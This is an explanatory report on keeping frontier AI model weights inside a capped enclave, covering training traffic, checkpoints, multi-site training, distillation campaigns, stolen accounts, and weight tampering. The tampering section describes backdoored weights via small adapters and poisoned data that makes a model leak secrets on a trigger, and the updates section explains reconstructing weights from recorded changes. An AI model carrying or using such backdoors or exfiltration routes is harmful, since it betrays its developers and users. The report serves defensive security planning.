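During training, a model's weights change every few seconds, thousands of chips constantly exchange them, and the training program keeps saving complete copies.

None of this has to leave the enclave if the whole job runs inside it. The training text only flows in, and engineers outside mainly need to see whether the model's error is falling. Reporting that error as one 4-byte number per ten-second step sends out about 35 KB per day. Training conflicts with a cap on outbound data only when some of the machines that need the weights are outside the enclave.

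### One step of sharded training

A model with one trillion parameters doesn't fit on one chip, so the company divides it into pieces called shards. Suppose it uses 10,000 chips, each of which permanently stores a ten-thousandth of the weights. One step then works as follows:

1. Each chip receives a different batch of text.
2. When the calculation reaches a layer, the chips send each other their pieces of it. Every chip assembles the complete layer, runs its batch through it and discards the pieces that belong to other chips.
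3. After the last layer, each chip measures the error on its batch and works backwards. The chips assemble each layer again and compute its gradients.
4. The chips add up their gradients over the network. Each one receives the totals only for the weights it stores.
5. Each chip updates its own weights, which requires no communication.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used this kind of sharding for the ordinary training runs in their traffic tests. Every weight reaches every chip during each training step, so someone who could read all the data arriving at one chip would see the entire model within seconds. Large runs usually also divide the layers, or the arithmetic within a layer, among groups of chips. Each chip then sees fewer of the weights, but the chips in a group must also exchange activations.

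| Link | What crosses it | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Between chips that share the work on a layer | Activations | Depends on the amount of text |
| Between all the chips that train together | Weights twice per step, gradients once | 2 TB each time, at 16 bits per number |
| From the chips to storage | Checkpoints | 14 TB per save |
| From the training machines to the machines that generate text, in reinforcement learning | New weights | 2 TB, or perhaps 20 GB for the changes alone |
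| From the enclave to engineers | The error and other statistics | Kilobytes or megabytes per day |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, has 1.34 TB of gradients per training step. With ten-second steps, a server would have to send and receive about 270 GB per second in total. RAND's suggested SL4 cap of 5% per year allows 50 GB per year for a 1 TB file, which this traffic would use up in a fifth of a second.

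The cap therefore has to surround the entire training cluster. RAND allows for this at SL4, where the protected setup can be a whole data centre. Inside it, the company has to rely on other protections, such as encrypted links between chips.

### Why training runs save so many copies

A checkpoint contains much more than the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, describe the usual arrangement, in which the model calculates with 16-bit weights but the training program also keeps a more precise 32-bit copy. Adam, a widely used optimiser, needs two more numbers for each weight:

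| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| The 16-bit weight | 2 |
| The 32-bit copy that the optimiser updates | 4 |
| A running average of the weight's gradient | 4 |
| A running average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 14 |

The training state of a model with one trillion parameters takes 14 TB, at 14 bytes per parameter. A program can reduce this to 12 TB by leaving out the 16-bit weights and recreating them from the higher-precision copy. A thief who only wants to run the model needs the weights, which take 0.5 TB at 4 bits each. The rest of the data is useful for continuing the training.

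Companies save checkpoints because large clusters often break down. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, and *MoFa* (2025) reports 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A single failed GPU can stop the entire job, and without a checkpoint the company would have to start training over.

The time between failures shrinks in proportion to the number of GPUs, according to *SPARe* (2026). *Checkmate* (2025) puts Meta's rate at 0.00002 failures per GPU per hour, so a cluster of 100,000 equally reliable GPUs would fail about every half hour. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports similar figures from a much smaller run of 504 GPUs, which saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours in one of its phases. The run lost an average of 0.98 hours of work across 23 abnormal stops.

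Saving too often also wastes time. *SPARe* quotes a formula for the interval that keeps the system running for the largest share of the time. If a save takes *s* minutes, a restart takes *r* minutes and failures come every *f* minutes on average, the best interval is:

*s* + √(*s*² + 2*s*(*f* + *r*))

If a save takes one minute and a restart takes 15 (both invented figures), and the cluster fails every three hours, the company should save every 21 minutes. If the cluster grows until it fails every half hour, the interval falls to under 11 minutes. Large runs typically save about every 30 minutes, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). One reason they don't save more often is that groups of eight GPUs write to disk over a shared storage network, which is often slower than the network they train on.

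### Keeping the checkpoints inside

A training run for a one-trillion-parameter model that saves a checkpoint every half hour writes 672 TB per day. If the company kept every checkpoint from a run as long as Llama 3's, it would have nearly 2,600 of them, totaling 36,000 TB. Staff may also want copies for testing the unfinished model or for a backup in another building.

The most important measure is to put the checkpoint disks inside the enclave, so that saving a checkpoint doesn't count against the output cap. At a cap of 50 GB per year, a single 14 TB checkpoint would take 280 years to export.

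RAND's rule that several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy can't work for 48 automatic saves a day. A developer could sensibly adapt it by approving a storage location and a set of rules in advance, letting the program save there without further approval, and requiring individual approval to copy a checkpoint anywhere else.

The rules should cover which checkpoints the program deletes. If it kept the three latest checkpoints in full, plus one set of 16-bit weights per day, it would hold 150 TB after 54 days instead of 36,000 TB. Deleting the rest leaves the company with fewer disks to guard and replace, but it doesn't make the remaining copies any harder to steal, and a thief needs only one good copy. Researchers are also somewhat less able to go back and study how the model developed.

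Encryption protects the weights on failed disks that leave the building. If each checkpoint has its own key, the company can also destroy that key to make every forgotten copy of the checkpoint unreadable. But the training program must be able to resume unattended after a crash, so it needs access to the current keys, and anyone who takes over the program gets that access too.

### Reinforcement learning and the machines that generate text

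In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The model then writes new answers with its changed weights. Companies usually run the writing and the training on separate groups of machines because, as Miahi and Belilovsky report, specialised software can generate text up to 12 times as fast as general training software.

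*SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes a setup in which the training machines send new weights to the generating machines, which send back text and scores. The text and scores usually take up less space than the weights. If the generating machines use old weights for too long, they produce answers that the current model might no longer give. In one run spread over several locations, sending out a 62 GB model took 14 minutes on average.

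Most of that data is unnecessary. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights don't change in a typical training step, because the update is too small to survive rounding. A weight of 0.5 has to move by about 0.002 before its 16-bit value changes, while a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. The 32-bit copy accumulates these movements until the 16-bit value changes, which takes roughly 650 steps in the same direction.

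The program PULSESync compares the 16-bit weights before and after each training step and sends only the positions and new values of those that changed, which is enough for the other machines to rebuild the weights exactly. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this cut each transfer from 14 GB to 140 MB.

The same hundredfold reduction would shrink a trillion-parameter model's update from 2 TB to 20 GB, although Miahi and Belilovsky measured the effect only on models with up to 7 billion parameters. Under a cap of 50 GB per year, one such update would take nearly five months to send. The company could also send updates less often. Fewer than 2% of the weights changed over eight steps, so one combined update would be at most about 40 GB, which is still most of a year's allowance. Eight separate updates would total 160 GB.

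The coding company Cursor has a training setup that is almost the opposite of an enclave. Cursor's *composer 2 technical report* mentions a reinforcement learning system that spans several regions. Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive* says the model has 1.04 trillion parameters and Cursor sent its weights through ordinary cloud storage to Fireworks AI, a separate company that ran the model. Fireworks AI says compression made the weight updates about 98% smaller and kept the clusters synchronized to within minutes. At 16 bits per weight, each compressed update would still be about 42 GB.

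To use a strict cap, a company would have to put the generating machines in the same enclave as the training machines. It could also have the same chips alternate between the two jobs, as some systems do, so the weights wouldn't have to move to separate machines.

The computers that run the model's training environments would also have to move inside the enclave, even though they don't need the weights. Cursor trained its model in hundreds of thousands of simulated coding environments. If 100,000 of these were outside the enclave and the model sent each one 10 tokens per second (an invented rate), the output would total 173 GB per day and exceed a year's allowance of 50 GB in about seven hours.

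### Why updates need the same protection as weights

An update might look less sensitive than a checkpoint because it contains only changes. But anyone with the starting weights can add up the changes. If *w*₀ is a weight at the start and *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the changes made at each step, then after *T* steps:

*w_T* = *w*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u_T*

Someone who knows a model's starting weights and records every change during training can calculate the final weights without seeing them. For example, a weight that starts at 0.50 and changes by +0.02, −0.01 and +0.03 must end at 0.54. Gradients are almost as useful to a thief, who can calculate the changes from them by applying the optimiser's rule. *Checkmate* uses the same method harmlessly, to back up a model by copying the gradients as they cross the network.

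The starting weights may be easy to get. A company that trains a model from scratch usually sets them to random numbers, which anyone with the program and its short seed can regenerate. If the company starts from a published model, the starting weights are already public.

A PULSESync update contains the new values of the weights that changed, not just the differences. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning changed 5–30% of a model's weights overall. A thief who recorded every update but never saw the starting weights would therefore have the current values of about 5–30% of the weights. Those weights would be scattered through the model, so they would probably be much less useful than the same number of weights from a few complete parts.

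A thief working under a cap on outgoing data would normally prefer the finished weights, since a full record of the updates can be many times larger. Stealing the updates is the greatest danger where they already leave the enclave for a legitimate reason, over a fast link, on a disc or into a log storage system. If a company encrypts its checkpoints but treats the updates as routine traffic, a thief could still use the updates to obtain the model.

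### Low-communication training between sites

Companies may want to train one model at several sites because no single site has enough chips or electricity. Under the SL5 Standard, each site would need its own enclave with no network link to the others, and any data above the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across sites infeasible.

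Researchers have been trying to reduce the amount of data that such training needs, though for reasons of cost and speed, not security. The best-known method is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then all the sites combine their progress. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, give the calculation. In its simplest form:

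Δ = average over the sites of (*w*_old − *w*_site)

*w*_new = *w*_old − Δ

If a weight starts at 0.50 and two sites move it to 0.56 and 0.52, then Δ is −0.04 and both sites continue from 0.54. The real method adds momentum, which carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds.

DiLoCo sends less data mainly by combining results less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin combined them every 500 steps, which cut the traffic between their two servers from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Each exchange can also use fewer bits. On a model with 2 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues found that rounding the exchanged numbers from 16 bits to 4 raised the error by only 0.09%. Rounding to 2 bits raised it by 32%, which they considered unacceptable.

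At 4 bits per number, one exchange for a trillion-parameter model is 500 GB. This is ten years' output under a cap of 50 GB per year. Other methods don't come much closer:

| What one site sends each time | Size for one trillion parameters | Time under a cap of 50 GB per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients or DiLoCo results at 16 bits | 2 TB | 40 years |
| DiLoCo results at 4 bits | 500 GB | 10 years |
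| PULSELoCo, a version of DiLoCo for reinforcement learning by Miahi and Belilovsky (scaled up from 7 billion parameters) | 230 GB | 4.6 years |
| PULSESync updates for machines that only generate text (same scaling) | 20 GB | 5 months |

Exchanging less often won't bring the total under the cap. Even one 500 GB exchange per day adds up to 183 TB per year, over 3,600 times the cap.

These methods can't fit under a cap meant to stop theft, because a DiLoCo exchange at 4 bits is as large as a 4-bit copy of the whole model. If a link is fast enough to finish an exchange in an hour, a thief can use it to copy the model in an hour. The cap is meant to make copying take years, so the sites would have to train for years between exchanges.

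*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same distances. But a thief could send a 4-bit copy of this model over such a link in 10 to 24 seconds. *DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a 107-billion-parameter model over a link of 1 gigabit per second, which could carry a 4-bit copy in about seven minutes.

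Google's new version also sends weights directly. It divides the model into 24 parts and synchronises one at each step. Each site, or "learner", sends its current weights for that part to a central program, which combines the weights from all the learners and sends back the result. Someone listening to this traffic would have a nearly current copy of the whole model after 24 steps, without needing the starting weights.

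Each learner keeps one copy of the model on its AI chips and another in its host computers' memory, and the central program keeps its own copy. With eight learners, that makes 17 copies, not counting saved checkpoints. When a failed learner rejoins after a long absence, another learner sends it a full copy of its own weights and optimiser state, which together contain three numbers per parameter.

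### One site, encrypted links or carried discs

The simplest way to keep weights confined is to train at one large site. A fire or power failure there can then stop the whole run, and the company can't use spare chips elsewhere. In one of Google's experiments with a small model, borrowing chips from other locations cut training time by up to 38%.

A company with one site can still benefit from using the new methods inside the enclave. Douillard and colleagues simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, which is about six times Meta's failure rate. The cluster spent 58% of its time on useful work with conventional training and 88% with the chips split into eight semi-independent groups, because a failure then interrupted only one group. The researchers still consider checkpoints an important fallback for extreme failures.

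A second option is to join several enclaves with fast encrypted links and apply the cap only to data leaving the whole group. Methods like DiLoCo can then run normally. But the cap no longer limits what crosses the links, so the links' security depends on the encryption equipment and its keys. A state could record the traffic for months and decrypt it if it later obtained the keys. A thief who broke into one site might also be able to take data from the others.

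Thiergart and colleagues already accept encrypted links for the outer SL5 Network, with two encryption devices from different suppliers in a row so that a flaw in one isn't enough to break the encryption. They list as an open question whether several such devices could protect long-distance links between enclaves from a state attacker. If they could, the ban on connecting enclaves would be harder to justify.

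The third option is to carry the data by courier. One exchange of 500 GB fits on an ordinary solid-state drive, but if eight sites each sent a drive to a central site every day and got one back, couriers would carry 1,600 drives during a 100-day run. Half of them would hold the new weights or enough information to calculate them. The company would have to track and eventually destroy every drive, and keep the encryption keys away from the couriers.

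Carrying drives also makes exchanges much less frequent. At ten seconds per step, a day contains 8,640 steps, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin exchanged results every 500 steps and Google every 24. The sites' copies might drift too far apart between exchanges for averaging to work well.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning with a daily exchange as a speculative example. Reinforcement learning seems more promising than pretraining because each step can take much longer while the model works on its tasks. If a step took ten minutes (an invented figure), 144 steps would pass between exchanges. Miahi and Belilovsky matched DiLoCo's results with PULSELoCo, but the machines in their largest test exchanged updates every eight steps, so their results don't show whether a day between exchanges would be too long.

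RAND's SL5 rules would prohibit even a daily courier. Each disc could hold at most 1% of the weights, which is 10 GB for a 1 TB model, so a 500 GB exchange would need 50 discs. At the limit of 50 GB per month, that exchange would take ten months.

A company with several sites could avoid frequent exchanges between them by giving each site a whole stage of training. One site could do the main training run, send the finished model to a second site for reinforcement learning, and then start on the next model. This requires only one carefully supervised transfer per model, but the company can't combine its sites for a single larger run.

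| Arrangement | Main advantage | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One large site | Training traffic never crosses the cap | Chips and electricity elsewhere; protection against the loss of the site |
| Encrypted links between enclaves | Low-communication training works normally | A hard limit on how fast weights can leave a site |
| Carried drives | Enclaves stay disconnected | Frequent exchanges, and possibly the quality of the model |
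| A complete job for each site | Few transfers | The ability to use all its chips on one run |

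## What stays exposed when the weights cannot be copied?

Even if nobody can copy a company's weights over a network, a rival could still find out how the company trained the model, or train an imitation on the model's answers. An intruder could use the model through an employee's account. Someone could also alter the weights, or carry a drive containing them out of the building.

### Ideas small enough to say aloud

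Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. Some help during training, such as a better way to arrange a model's layers, while others improve a finished model or make it cheaper to run. The most valuable can be explained very briefly. Experts at RAND's workshop in May 2025 said even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

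An output cap doesn't stop ideas from leaking. A 2 KB description of one would cross a link capped at 55 MB per day in about three seconds, and an employee who remembers the idea doesn't need the link.

Stolen insights can save a rival a lot of money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that pace, the compute needed falls by a factor of eight in two years. If costs fall in proportion, a rival who was two years behind and stole everything the leader had learned in that time could match a $200 million training run for about $25 million.

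A rival who steals a technique still needs chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas someone with the weights can run the model straight away. The exposure of techniques therefore weakens the case for an enclave mainly where the thief is a state or a large company that can train frontier models itself. A criminal group usually can't, and would have little use for a stolen technique except to sell it. But a technique can improve every model its new owner trains, while stolen weights provide only one.

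Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, which means dividing up the research so that few people know all of it. Their five levels for insights mirror the levels for weights:

| Level for insights | How the company divides its research |
|---|---|
| 1 | No compartments yet; only basic security |
| 2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| 3 | Formal compartments, each with a list of authorised people, and monitoring of what passes between them |
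| 4 | Encryption separates the compartments, so a planted employee can reach only one |
| 5 | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments; no remote work on the insights, restricted travel and living quarters on site |

The top levels would be hard on an AI company because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. These levels also can't stop someone from talking. The experts considered the most serious threat to be spying through people, such as bribing employees or drawing them out in conversation.

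Protecting the weights is still part of protecting the insights, since stolen weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies to secure the weights first and then add the other measures. A company can choose different security levels for the two, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

### Training an imitation on the answers

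Distillation means training one model on the output of another. AI companies routinely do it with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also distill a company's model by asking it a great many questions and training its own model on the answers.

In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, the company accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service this way. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

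| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents and use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and other technical clues, and traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Google has complained of a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

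The US government made its most detailed accusation on September 8, in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The advisory accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Three weeks later, OpenAI attributed the core of a campaign it had stopped in July to people working for Moonshot.

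ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the September claims "unfounded accusations or smears". Four of the companies didn't immediately reply to the reporter's questions. The commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including in the US, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, Beijing had itself accused American firms of training their models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

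It is fairly clear that some Chinese companies distill American models. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told a US Senate committee in April that the evidence was strong. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* describes a later investigation, based on more than 300 documents, that also found industrial-scale distillation. The claims about particular models are weaker. When US officials said in July that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's Greg Brockman wouldn't confirm the claim, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*.

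A cap loose enough for a mass-market service can't prevent distillation. If each of the 16 million exchanges returned 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), the answers would total 32 GB. By the earlier estimate, Gemini 4 Neon sends that much to API customers in about half an hour. Under the five-year cap of 55 MB per day, sending the same amount would take 19 months, but the cap would also shut out most paying customers.

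### How much ability an imitation gains

The published experiments show large gains on narrow tasks. *The Distillation Game* used written-out solutions from GPT, Claude and Gemini models to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model (*The Distillation Game* (2026)). These are its scores on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (harder problems) |
|---|---|---|
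| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Solutions from a frontier company's model | 52–55% | 12–16% |

The gain on the easier problems was very large, but part of it may come only from the small model learning to write out the steps. On the harder problems, the solutions helped little more than answers alone. The small model generally learned most from the full reasoning, less from summaries of it, and least from answers alone. A company that keeps a model's reasoning inside the enclave to save bandwidth therefore also makes the model harder to imitate.

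*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model with 4 billion parameters that learned from GPT-5.2's text. With the best method, its scores rose by 21 to 41 percentage points on four sets of competition mathematics problems, but by less than two points on three other tests. Both experiments used models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so they are weak evidence of what a large developer would gain.

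People who follow the industry disagree about how much distillation helps. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mostly use distilled data to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and that the big improvements come from the reinforcement learning. But Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and that distillers also collect tasks for it, so another company's model can help at that stage too. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* concludes that distillation can help a developer catch up much faster, but calls the effect of the campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* says that training on a rival's output mainly helps a developer catch up, not overtake.

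Distillation considerably weakens the commercial case for an enclave, because a well-funded rival can get part of a model's ability without stealing anything from its servers. The rival can also publish the model it trains, since that model is its own. Distillation weakens the security case less. An imitator learns only from the answers the service provides, while a thief gets the whole model and can remove its refusals. Outsiders also can't distil unreleased models, whose weights may be the most worth protecting.

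### Using the model through somebody else's account

An intruder who steals a password can use the model through the permitted interface without accessing the weight file. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords or trick employees into revealing theirs.

The company can watch this intruder's requests and close the account, as it can with any customer. Because the intruder has to keep sending requests, the risk of discovery adds up. If the company has a 1% chance per day of noticing (an invented figure), it has a 63% chance of noticing within 100 days and a 95% chance within 300. A thief who copies the weights runs this risk only until the copying is finished.

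The interface also limits how much the intruder can do in the meantime. At RAND's example rate of 100 tokens per second, one set of credentials yields at most 8.6 million tokens per day. Someone with a copy of the weights, by contrast, can run the model on as many chips as they can find.

*OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) gives the company's account of a July attack that used thousands of accounts. OpenAI noticed low-level activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28 the number of users had reached 15,000. OpenAI shut the campaign down that day, banned accounts and fixed the flaw they had relied on.

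Still, it took four weeks, and the group kept the answers it had already collected. Closing accounts doesn't always work for long. Anthropic describes resellers who replace each banned account with a new one, including a network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

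A short intrusion can also do serious damage. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack may need only a few hours of access, and an employee's account may have fewer filters than a customer's. The contractors who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview without its biology filters had access for about two weeks.

Misuse through the interface is a reason to monitor staff accounts as carefully as customers' accounts and to keep the filters on wherever possible. It isn't an argument against the enclave, because stolen passwords will remain common and the enclave limits a thief to temporary use of a model they might otherwise have copied and kept.

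### Tampering and stolen drives

An attacker may want to change a model instead of stealing it, for example to make it write insecure code for certain customers. Capping output doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has to send data in. The change can also be small. The smallest LoRA adapter for a 16,384-by-16,384 matrix takes only 66 KB, but it alters every weight in the matrix by adding the product of two lists of numbers.

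A company can record a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved weights and have every server check the weights against it before loading them. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. Inference verification gives some protection after loading, because altered weights will eventually produce answers that the trusted copy wouldn't. Neither check helps if a saboteur tampered with the model during training, because the approved weights already contain the change. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who discuss tampering only where it helps a thief, mention poisoned training data that could make a model leak secrets in response to a certain trigger.

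The restricted interface is more useful against tampering than the cap is. If none of the permitted functions can change the stored weights, and several people have to approve every update, a saboteur has to corrupt the approval process or the training data. So tampering is a reason to control what enters the enclave as strictly as what leaves it.

Physical theft bypasses both limits. A pocket-sized drive can hold 1 TB, which would take 50 years to transfer at 55 MB per day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, including removing storage devices, armed break-ins and military takeover. Their level 3 measures include a ban on removable media, and their level 4 measures include tamper-resistant server racks and searches of people leaving secure areas. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the most elaborate physical measures were worth the money, while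 those from intelligence agencies mostly thought them essential.

Encryption makes a stolen drive useless without the key, but it doesn't protect a running server from someone who can attack its hardware. The risk of physical theft hardly weakens the case for a cap, because much of a cap's purpose is to make thieves send people into the building, past guards and cameras, instead of working from another country. The company or the police might then catch them.

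### Could better security make an AI race worse?

A reviewer of Greenblatt's proposal for upload limits objected that security good enough to resist states might make an AI race feel safer to join. A company or government that expects a rival to steal whatever it builds has less to gain from rushing ahead, and strong security removes that restraint. The reviewer thought this would matter most if the world needed a long pause in AI development, but tentatively concluded that preventing theft was good on balance.

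The reply is that theft would itself speed up the race. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn, though not in answer to this objection, that stolen insights "could compress years of AI progress" and that stolen weights give their new owner a working model with no further research. The company that was ahead would then have a closer rival and less room to slow down for safety. The researchers don't claim that keeping capabilities from spreading is always better for society, which they call a highly contested question.

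Which effect is larger depends on whether weak security holds developers back, and there is little sign that it has. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it couldn't yet stop states or sophisticated insiders from stealing its weights, and it released more capable models later that year. If the risk of theft didn't make the company wait, removing that risk probably wouldn't speed it up much. A government might be more cautious, especially if it had to decide whether to pay for a huge project that a rival could steal in its first week. For the companies building frontier models now, the greater danger seems to be that theft would speed up a race already under way.
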